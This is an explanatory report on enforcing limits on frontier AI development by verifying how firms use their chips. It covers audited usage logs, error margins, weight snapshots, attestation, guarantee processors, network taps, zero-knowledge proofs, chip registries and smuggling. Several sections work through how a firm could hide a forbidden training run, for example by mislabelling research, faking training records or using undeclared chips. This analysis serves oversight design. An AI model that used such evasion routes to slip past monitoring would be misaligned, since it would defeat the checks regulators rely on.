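The published report would contain the shares, the conversion ratios and an account of how the firm and its auditor made the estimate. It would also list possible mistakes, discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen would also have the report describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, which the firm would pick at random in proportion to the compute they used.

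Even a sample that small would very likely include part of a large forbidden run. Suppose a firm with 100,000 H100-equivalents has the allocation in the second column, and so logs about 3.7 million GPU-hours of non-capabilities R&D every two weeks. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 GPU-hours if the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed. If the firm hid the whole run in this category in one two-week period, the run would make up 19 percent of the logged hours, and the chance that at least one of 30 picks would land on it is more than 99 percent. Spreading the run over a year would hardly lower that chance, because there would be 26 samples instead of one.

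But 30 picks are too few for a large fleet. If the firm had 20 times as many chips, the same run would make up less than 1 percent of the category, and the chance of picking it would fall to about one in four. The sample would have to grow with the fleet. The firm also writes the descriptions, so a pick is useful only if the auditor can compare the description with the code. The auditor, not the firm, should draw the sample.

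Dean and Larsen want firms to publish these reports where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's frontier AI act requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They concede that executives could still lie or be deceived by their staff. Even so, they expect a legal duty to make firms check their figures, because the chief executive and board would be liable for them.

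Financial filings already contain information similar to usage logs. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that at least 66 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But the filing measures dollars, which may not match chip time, and the estimate does not separate capability research from safety research.

Anthropic has also come closest to a trial. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, includes a measure of how the company allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data, and to have them monitor such measures. This would test whether outsiders can check the numbers at a willing firm, but would reveal less about whether they could at a firm with something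 to hide, which is the case that matters for enforcement. A separate problem is that auditors may not want to find violations.

### Compute accounting

A log like this can also help to enforce a cap on single training runs. In a method that Scher and Thiergart (2024) call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Their paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is mainly about treaties between states, but they note that many of the same mechanisms would work for domestic rules.

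The method works by subtraction. If U is the number of GPU-hours that remain unexplained, s the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u the fraction of that speed that the chips reach, and C the cap in FLOP, the firm has made its case when

U × 3,600 × s × u < C

The verifier only has to account for enough of the chip time spent on legitimate work, without having to find or even suspect a forbidden run. This suits a regulator overseeing a large developer, whose legitimate work takes up nearly all its chip time.

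The hard part is deciding which hours count as explained, since the firm could make up entries in its own log. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier rerun some of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. If the firm recorded a job truthfully, the second run should give matching results and use a similar amount of chip time. However, repeating even 1 percent of the work of a 100,000-chip fleet would take the equivalent of 1,000 H100s running around the clock.

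Verifiers could also try to infer the type of work from outward signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult against a determined state, though it might work if the verifier could see the code for a while and learn what each type of job looks like. Any such method makes errors, and if it mistakes 5 percent of training hours for inference, those hours belong in U even though the log has an entry for them. Scher and Thiergart call the final argument "non-trivial" for most classification methods and consider the whole task difficult.

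A company is probably easier to audit than a state, because a court can order it to hand over records and its staff can report it without committing treason. But re-running a job confirms only that the firm did a certain calculation. That is enough to enforce a cap on single runs, but to enforce a cap on the share of compute that goes to research, the auditor also needs to know why the firm did the calculation.

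### How much room a 6 percent error leaves

Dean and Larsen do not think that their basic method could verify a slowdown, because firms would have strong reasons to get around a limit that costs them money. They estimate that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but nobody has measured it. The calculations below treat the 6 percent as a share of all the firm's chip time.

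A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents provides 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. An unexplained 6 percent is about 2 million GPU-hours, equal to 6,000 chips running continuously. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP could fit in the unexplained time. Over a year, the unexplained compute would total about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

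| Cap on a single run (FLOP) | Time for unexplained hours to add up to the cap | Runs at the cap that fit in a year | Error needed to rule out one such run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 days | 75 | 0.08% |
| 10^25 | 7 weeks | 7 | 0.8% |
| 10^26 | 16 months | None | 8% |

With a 6 percent auditing error, the log provides very little assurance that a firm is obeying a limit of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Auditors would have to cut the error by a factor of about 75. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, a firm could hide a new model every seven weeks. Of the three thresholds, the error is small enough only for the 10^26 in California's act, and even then a firm could finish a hidden run by continuing it into a second year.

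The largest developers have much bigger fleets than the example. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for more than 2 million H100s. In a fleet 20 times the size of the example, a 6 percent error would be large enough to hide a 10^26 run in under four weeks. To rule out such a run over a year, auditors would need to reduce the error to 0.4 percent. A log with a 6 percent error would therefore be too inaccurate for enforcing any of the three caps on such a firm.

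The same error does much less damage to a cap on the share of compute used for research, which is the rule Dean and Larsen want. Suppose the cap is 15 percent and the firm hides another 6 percent, so its true share is 21 percent. On Gan's square-root assumption, it works about 18 percent faster than it would at the cap. A firm that started at the 66 percent in the example allocation would work at 48 percent of its old speed if it complied and 56 percent if it cheated, so most of the slowdown would remain.

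A tighter cap is more sensitive. Under a 5 percent cap, the same hidden 6 percent would speed up research by nearly half.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute. If the regulator sets this cap as a fixed number of GPU-hours, the company's usage logs must become more accurate as its fleet grows, because the same percentage error covers more GPU-hours. A cap of 5 million GPU-hours every two weeks equals 15 percent of the capacity of a 100,000-chip fleet. Once the fleet reaches 250,000 chips, a 6 percent error in the logs also comes to 5 million GPU-hours, and the company could do twice the research the cap allows without being detected.

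A regulator could allow for the error by setting a lower cap, such as 9 percent to keep the true share below 15 percent. Honest firms would then lose six percentage points of their research compute because others might cheat. How much error to accept is partly a political choice, as it was in nuclear arms control. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from seismology. The treaty that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. The essay also warns that every extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information. That applies to these logs because auditors would need to see code, datasets and transcripts to reduce the error, and developers most want to protect that material.

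Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. By their reasoning, the log has to work well enough for a temporary measure.

### Research under another heading

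Among the sources of the auditor's error, Dean and Larsen worry most about mislabeled capability research and research on computers outside the log. Both can happen without anyone lying. If a safety team's compute is unlimited and a capability team's is scarce, managers will tend to describe mixed projects as safety work, and each description may be defensible.

The broad definition of capabilities is the main protection against mislabelling. A project with both kinds of benefit counts toward the cap, so a firm gains nothing by adding a safety goal to it. The definition also puts some useful safety research under the cap, which would disadvantage the researchers who do it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a more flexible alternative, in which auditors estimate how much a firm's models would improve if it used its safety teams' findings, and the regulator adjusts the allowance accordingly.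 That might be fairer, but auditors would have to predict the results of research, which developers themselves find hard. The Project also suggests starting with a small allowance for published safety research, about 5 percent of compute, so that little is lost even if firms use all of it on capabilities.

Computing done outside the firm is harder to deal with because it does not appear in the firm's log. A developer might have a partner run experiments, or use a competitor's model to do its research. Dean and Larsen would require the firm to state that it does neither. Such a statement would help a prosecutor because it is easier to prove false than an estimate with an error margin. If the supplier of the outside computing also keeps a log, the hours should appear there as external inference under the developer's API key. This check works better the more firms the rule covers.

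Customer data creates a similar gap. When a customer uses a model to write software, the record of that work may be good training material. If the firm trains on it, chip time logged as customer service has helped to build the next model. Dean and Larsen address this by recording whether each inference job feeds into training and counting those that do toward capabilities. In their example, these jobs use 2 percent of compute, or about 670,000 GPU-hours every two weeks for a 100,000-chip fleet. The AI Futures Project's rule against training on customer data is stricter.

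Either rule requires the auditor to track how data is used later, because a firm might decide to train on a conversation months after publishing the allocation for that period. The disclosure would then need correcting. Zero-retention accounts should be safer, because the firm has promised to keep nothing. But without transcripts, the auditor can't check who was really using these accounts or for what.

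### Whether other limits need the same records

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development needs records like these, unless it involves switching the chips off. He writes that auditors have to verify that the chips they can see are doing what the firm claims and that the firm has no others, because a firm could evade almost any restriction by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. He reports medium confidence in the argument.

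His case is strongest for rules that aren't about compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed that firms do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. To enforce that, an auditor must account for all internal inference to confirm that no chip in the company is running a newer model for its researchers. The auditor must also check that researchers aren't using the newer model through a customer account. A rule that requires safeguards, such as a monitor on every agent, has the same weakness, since the firm could switch the monitor off on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

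Conditional rules such as IFP's also need these records. Someone would have to know how much compute the risky research was using beforehand and verify afterwards that that compute had moved to other work.

A cap on large training runs is the best counterexample. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, which requires moving far more data than sending text to customers. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a model together. An inspector would check the cabling and traffic without needing to see any code or know what each job was for.

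This works only if the cap is high enough. A single group of 128 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed with no outside link, would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than eight months but would need more than six years to reach 10^25. So the slow links could replace a log for a cap at 10^25, but not for the draft treaty's cap. Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, makes a more modest claim for its design in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The design would verify either that no frontier training takes place at a site or that such training would cost too much to be worthwhile for a model ten or more times the size of current ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across scattered sites could weaken such restrictions.

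Lifland partly allows for this case. He calls the records "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" and says that delaying training runs is not enough by itself. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms in small experiments, and all those improvements would arrive at once when a regulator approved a large run. Others could also steal them in the meantime. Slow links between groups of chips do not prevent small experiments, so a regulator who wants to slow research still needs to know what the chips were doing. This matters because several writers treat limits on research inputs as the standard case. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a cap on R&D compute as its example of pacing, and ChinaTalk calls limits on firms' inputs and methods the most representative version so far.

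A regulator might instead measure models rather than chips. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over time and proposed using perplexity to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. With an agreed schedule for perplexity, a regulator would not need to distinguish safety research from capability research, and a firm could use its compute as it liked. But a firm has to submit a model before anyone can score it, and finding a model trained in secret would require the search for hidden chips that Lifland describes.

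That search is still necessary in every counterexample to his argument. An inspector who checks the cabling has to know where all the chips are, and compute accounting fails if the total number of chip-hours is wrong. Even after ordering the chips switched off, a regulator has to establish that none are running elsewhere. A regulator needs the allocation records to enforce limits on research and on internal use of new models, but could probably enforce a high cap on single runs without them.

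## Records made by the chips and by devices attached to them

Someone who carefully falsified a company's usage log would make its entries agree with one another, so an auditor needs a second record that the company can't edit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. These tools could be inside the computer's chips, next to them, or on the cables that connect them.

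The simplest of these devices is an electricity meter. Large training runs draw high, steady power, and data centres already measure it. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software using power readings, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms from power readings alone. A regulator could use these signals to decide where to investigate, but would need a record of the computation itself to prove a violation.

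### Snapshots of the model

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, sets out an early and detailed design for a record made by the chips themselves. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of it, made up of millions or billions of numbers that change at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software (firmware) would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy that piece to the company's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if the data changes. The firmware would then either store the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the regulator trusts. The moments have to be random because a company that could predict them could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.

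The regulator sees only the hash, but the company can't later produce different weights that match it. For each snapshot, the company must then supply a record of the training that produced those weights: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the full model saved along the way. The same data and settings produce almost exactly the same weights, so the regulator can tell from a genuine record how much compute the run used and what went into it.

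Checking a record by repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Inspectors would instead pick a few stretches between saved copies of the model, repeat only those, and see whether each result comes close to the next copy. The results can't match exactly, because small hardware effects make even two runs of the same training drift apart. A cheat might exploit that tolerance. Shavit adapts the method from proof of learning, a technique for showing who trained a model. Researchers have constructed false records that pass the original test. His problem is harder, because the company knows the true record and might spend more on a convincing fake than the run itself cost. He leaves a provably secure method to future work.

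Shavit offers some partial remedies. The company could commit to its data and settings before the run, when it can't know which weights the snapshots will capture. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, where training itself produces much of the data. Every run would also have to start from weights generated by a known random procedure, so that a company couldn't report one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so the company would have to submit its record without knowing how they would check it.

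To protect trade secrets, the company would at first hand over only hashes of the training record. It would later load the record itself into a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would learn only whether the record passed and whether the run obeyed the rules. The company would lose time to the pauses and have to store the full copies of the model, each of which may take up terabytes. Shavit doesn't measure the total overhead, but notes that companies would accept 1 percent much more easily than 20 percent.

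### How many chips to check

The inspectors also have to confirm that the chips keep accurate records. They would pick chips at random and either visit them or have the company ship them to a neutral site. They would then check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but he expects most attacks to leave damage that an inspector would find.

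If a share f of the company's chips took part in a forbidden run and the inspectors check k chips, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the chips serve the forbidden run, each check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. When f is 1 percent, checking 300 chips finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Checking 100 gives 63 percent. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work as well on two million chips as on 100,000 if f is the same.

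The formula assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of chips, select from it at random, and can make the company present the exact chips selected. It also assumes that every chip used in the run carries evidence of it. Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of chips would have no snapshot from a given month. Accounting for those chips lowers the chance of detection in the example from 95.1 to 94.3 percent.

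Errors in checking the training records could matter much more. If inspectors independently recognised half of the false records, the chance of detection would fall to 78 percent. If the company had a method of faking records that always worked, the chance could fall to almost nothing, however many chips the inspectors checked.

A limit applies to a number of operations, and a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. A company can reduce that share further by spreading the run over a longer period. The table uses Shavit's figures for a 90 percent chance of catching a year-long run. The last column scales them to 2 million chips, roughly the fleet of a very large developer.

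| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 60,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 15,400 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 1,200 |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about fifteen inspectors could cover the second row even in the larger fleet. In that fleet, the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope for in a usage log would be large enough to hide a run of the same size about every two and a half days. Sampling chips would therefore be cheap and a far stronger check than auditing the log, if the problem of false training records were solved.

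The figures are for a run that uses every chip at full speed. Real runs need more chips, which makes them easier to find. But a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove that the run broke it, so the 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least twice the listed size. The calculation is also based on finding a run within 30 days of its end, which may be too late to stop a firm that expects a decisive lead. Shavit suggests that regulators could catch runs in progress by using a lower threshold and inspecting chips continuously, which would take more inspections.

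### Attestation and metered licences

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could report reliably from a distance. In attestation, a device uses a secret key to sign a statement about its own state or activity. Nvidia's H100 has such a key fused into it at the factory and starts only with firmware whose signature it has checked. Code and data go into a sealed environment that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read, and the device produces a signed statement. This might confirm that a job used less than a certain amount of compute, without showing the regulator the code or data.

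Cloud companies already sell this kind of protection, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable at limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. For a training run, thousands of chips must together support one statement, and Ansari reports that Nvidia's version does not yet cover jobs on several chips. His source is a 2025 report that expected Nvidia to add this in its next generation, so the limit may be out of date.

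A more lasting difficulty is that a training limit has to work even when the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware, tries to bypass it. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in similar protections on Intel processors. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that makes tampering evident, rather than hardware that is tamper-proof. That standard fits a system of penalties, because a company that can't hide its tampering can be punished for it.

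A meter gives the regulator less information, since it only counts operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari describes a stronger design by James Petrie, with up to 10,000 small circuits spread across a chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the circuit shuts down part of the chip until the regulator signs a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, and the regulator would learn nothing about the model.

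But counting each chip's operations can't enforce a cap on individual training runs. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed performs 10^24 operations every seven hours, whether it is training or serving customers. Any allowance large enough for ordinary business would also be large enough for a forbidden run. The meters would be more useful as a check on the company's log, because a log that leaves out chip time would show fewer operations than the meters do.

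Slowing a chip down when its licence expires may not be enough either. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. A fleet of 100,000 such chips would match 1,000 chips at full speed, and could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

### Guarantee processors

Enforcing a cap on single runs requires meters that can identify which chips are working on the same model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would do this, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). It puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to all the instructions and data that go in and out. Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed messages,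 so together they can add up the compute used on one model without counting any of it twice.

The devices would output a signed claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, while keeping the exact number and the technical details private. They could also support the claim a regulator most needs, that nobody has trained a model above the limit on a particular set of chips. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the key that signs these claims and could also be set to destroy the chip.

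To let the rules change as AI does, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, and block the chip if it misses an update. They also want the whole design to be open source so that people who don't trust the manufacturer can examine it.

Sending all traffic through another processor might slow the chip down, and Ansari finds no published work on how much. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security or on the complexity of the rules. These compromises might be acceptable to a domestic regulator, since a company has fewer means of attacking the hardware than a state does and more to fear from a court.

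### Network taps and re-computation

A device attached to the network cables could work with existing chips. This device, called a network tap, copies the traffic between machines and sends the regulator only hashes of it, while the company keeps the traffic itself. The regulator later picks a time slot at random, and the company loads the matching traffic into a sealed computer on its own premises. Software on that computer repeats the work the company says it was doing and reports to the regulator whether that work would have produced the recorded traffic.

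The sampling formula also works for slices of chip time instead of whole chips. If the regulator draws slices in proportion to chip time and 3,700 checks find no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that false entries cover less than 0.08 percent of chip time. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, that is enough to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP over a year. At one GPU-hour per slice, the checks would repeat less than a thousandth of a percent of the fleet's yearly work. This takes far less computing than re-running 1 percent of all jobs, but only if the sealed computer can repeat each slice separately and every false entry fails the test.

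The test also requires that the same calculation always give the same result. GPU training normally doesn't meet this requirement, because the order in which chips add numbers varies and affects the rounding. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that exact repeatability added 1.6 to 8.2 percent overhead when training a model of 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. For one common way of splitting larger models across chips, the existing repeatable settings reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The paper proposes new software to avoid this loss.

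Honest companies would sometimes fail the test too. If faulty hardware made one slice in a thousand wrong, 3,700 checks a year would produce three or four failures at a company that had followed the rules. Fining every failure would punish innocent companies and so weaken deterrence. Regulators should therefore inspect a mismatch more closely before imposing a penalty, and they would first have to measure the normal fault rate.

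Taps between servers also miss the traffic among chips inside a single server, and they suit inference better than training, which moves far more data. A regulator could begin with inference, because every hour confirmed as serving customers helps account for how the chips were used, even if nobody can yet verify the training jobs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Taps and snapshots both require a computer that the company trusts with its secrets and the regulator trusts to give correct results. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove that need. Until recently, it looked impractical for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for the training itself. The fastest existing system takes up to 15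 minutes to prove one pass through a model of 13 billion parameters, and a large training run takes millions of steps on a much bigger model.

Their proposal saves work by proving only samples of the training computation. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During the run, the chips hash several intermediate results in every layer at each step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor can challenge any step. The company repeats that step on its own chips, and proof software checks a random part of the arithmetic against the published hashes. The auditor receives a proof that the company followed the procedure it committed to, and possibly that its total compute stayed under a threshold, but never sees the design, the data or the weights.

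Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of the added cost comes from making training exactly repeatable. They assembled the estimate from separate components, and nobody has measured the cost on a complete system. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years and list thirteen problems to solve first.

Their first version would also miss much of current practice. It covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. A company could stay within a limit in the training that the proof covers and exceed the limit in the rest. A proof about one run also doesn't rule out another run on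 chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

### The state of the engineering

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are ready now, but mechanisms that would record or limit training on the chip still need research and development (R&D). The table combines his ratings with the estimates above.

| Method | What the regulator sees | Cost to the developer | Readiness in 2026 |
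|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes and test results | Not measured | Needs R&D |
| Attestation | Signed statement about a job | Unclear for large clusters | On sale for cloud security; regulatory use needs R&D |
| Metered licences | Operation counts | Under 1% of chip area | Needs R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Signed claim about a model | Unknown | Needs R&D |
| Network taps with re-computation | Hashes and test results | 1.6–8.2% for repeatability in a small test | In development |
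| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof of a claim | 2–10% (estimate) | Proof of concept in about three years |

The time to deployment matters at least as much as the overhead. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began at the start of 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow slightly longer, six to ten years, for special verification chips. Both schedules are far too slow for the temporary research cap that Larsen and Dean would start in January 2027. That cap would have to rely on logs, auditors and perhaps taps.

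Few people work on these devices. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, describes a small group of engineers developing them. The engineering firm Amodo Design is one of the companies involved. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. They discussed confidential computing, re-computation, zero-knowledge proofs and analog sensors, so the field has not settled on one method.

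### Blocking a run instead of recording it

A guarantee processor that adds up a model's training compute could also halt the training at the limit. The company would then gain nothing from trying to exceed the limit, so the regulator would not need a fine to deter it. This is most valuable against a firm that expects a decisive lead, because fines may not deter it.

Prevention makes penalties unnecessary only if every chip the company can get has the block and nobody can remove it. Otherwise the law still needs penalties, though for other offences, such as tampering with a chip or buying one without the block. These may be easier to prove than a training violation, because the evidence is a physical object. For prevention to work, the hardware must also be able to detect what the rule forbids. A guarantee processor could count FLOP, but it couldn't determine whether an experiment was for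 safety or capability research. A cap on the share of compute used for research would therefore still depend on records and penalties.

An inspector with a record can ask the company why a run exceeded the limit, and can re-examine old evidence when better tests exist. An automatic block would stop the job before the company could explain, and would stop a lawful job if it misclassified it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown of the chip too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system.

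Whoever holds the keys for disabling chips remotely also gains power over everyone who depends on those chips. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone that power, and that the main objection to remote disabling is therefore political. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share control.

The most ambitious proposal for prevention is to stop making chips that can train large models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Two of them, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it to Nautilus. Manufacturers would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. The chips could also be made to accept only approved models. The researchers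 assume that the United States and China both want a pause, as long as each can verify that the other has paused.

Chips designed for inference already exist, but Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort, so future chips would have to be designed to perform poorly at training. They rate this as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to four years.

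*Exstill* (2026) describes a highly specialised chip whose circuits are built for one model architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations for each token). The owner can load the weights of a newly trained model with the same architecture, but cannot switch to a different architecture. This is a serious drawback in a competitive market, but it would matter less during a ten-year pause, when few new models would appear.

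If the pause worked as planned, nobody could use the new chips to train models for medicine or climate research, or to run safety experiments that require training. Developers could still get better results from existing models by using more compute for inference.

It would also take years to remove the need for records, because data centres would still be full of chips capable of training. Fithian says that tools for verifying those chips are still in development, but he thinks the scale of a violation makes verification easier. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which a company could hardly hide. This argument is persuasive for a limit near the frontier, but much less so for the draft treaty's far lower ceiling.

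### Chips already installed

Every mechanism inside the chip is missing from millions of chips that companies already own. Firmware updates could help with some of these. Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and an H100 already has several of the security features that Shavit's snapshots require. Other chips lack these features, and some may be impossible to upgrade or even to find.

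Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones get faster. That is true if the limit rises with the compute used to train the strongest models, because a shrinking share of the world's compute can't produce those models. But older chips could still exceed a fixed limit. If OpenAI's 2025 fleet was as large as Epoch AI estimates, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes at 40 percent of peak speed. If just a thousandth of those chips stayed in service without monitoring, they could complete a run of that size in under three weeks.

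Devices outside the chip are the more promising option for chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that methods that work with any type of chip might cover chips without built-in security. It also discusses concentrating chips in facilities where the operator can cut all power from a single point, which would give inspectors fewer places to watch.

If nobody trusts the monitoring, the last resort is to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses this for rival states, which could power down or disconnect their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. An inspector can check that a machine has no power without learning anything about the owner's models. But the owner loses all income from serving customers, which makes the limit much more expensive to obey.

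## Finding unrecorded computing through inventories, auditors and whistleblowers

Usage logs, snapshots and network taps cover only the chips that a regulator knows about. A firm could do forbidden training on undeclared chips, and it wouldn't need many. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 80 H100s complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, 800 complete one of 10^25, and 8,000 complete one of 10^26. A regulator can look for undeclared chips in sales records and at data centres. It also depends on auditors and employees to report what they know.

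### Counting chips from the factory on

AI chips are easiest to count when they are new, because few companies make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. A regulator could start from TSMC's production records and use serial numbers to trace each chip to its buyer.

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, which makes it harder to trace. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, therefore proposed that the Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of export-controlled chips.

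A regulator can look for missing chips by comparing two independent counts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000 at the company's sites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000. Epoch AI estimates that they have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

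Trade records reveal only some of the missing chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and counted only those explicitly mentioned. It says its total almost certainly understates the problem.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Smaller groups of chips could stay in private hands as long as nobody networks them into a larger cluster, rotates them among sites to avoid monitoring, or uses them for forbidden training. Member states could demand inspections of sites they suspect.

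A registry makes violations easier to prove as well as to find. An unregistered cluster is itself a violation, whatever its chips were doing. Without a registry, an inspector who found the cluster would have to show that its chips had trained a model above the limit, perhaps months after someone deleted the model.

A developer might try to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites, each below the registration line. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that the treaty's registration rule count chip memory as well as computing speed. Its simulations suggest that this would nearly double the cost of evasion. MIRI also relies on an early inventory that would leave few spare chips to hide, inspections at random or on suspicion, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter most, because technicians would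 have to visit every site. MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered. But the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and nobody has tried the countermeasures.

Electricity use can reveal large sites but not small ones. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 8,000 of them need about 11 megawatts, and a utility would know of a customer that size. Eighty need about 110 kilowatts, less than a typical American supermarket uses. Power records could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but would be little help in enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

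### Checking where the chips are

The best evidence on how well governments keep track of AI chips comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two published estimates are close to that number but use different units. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's median in that unit is about 660,000.

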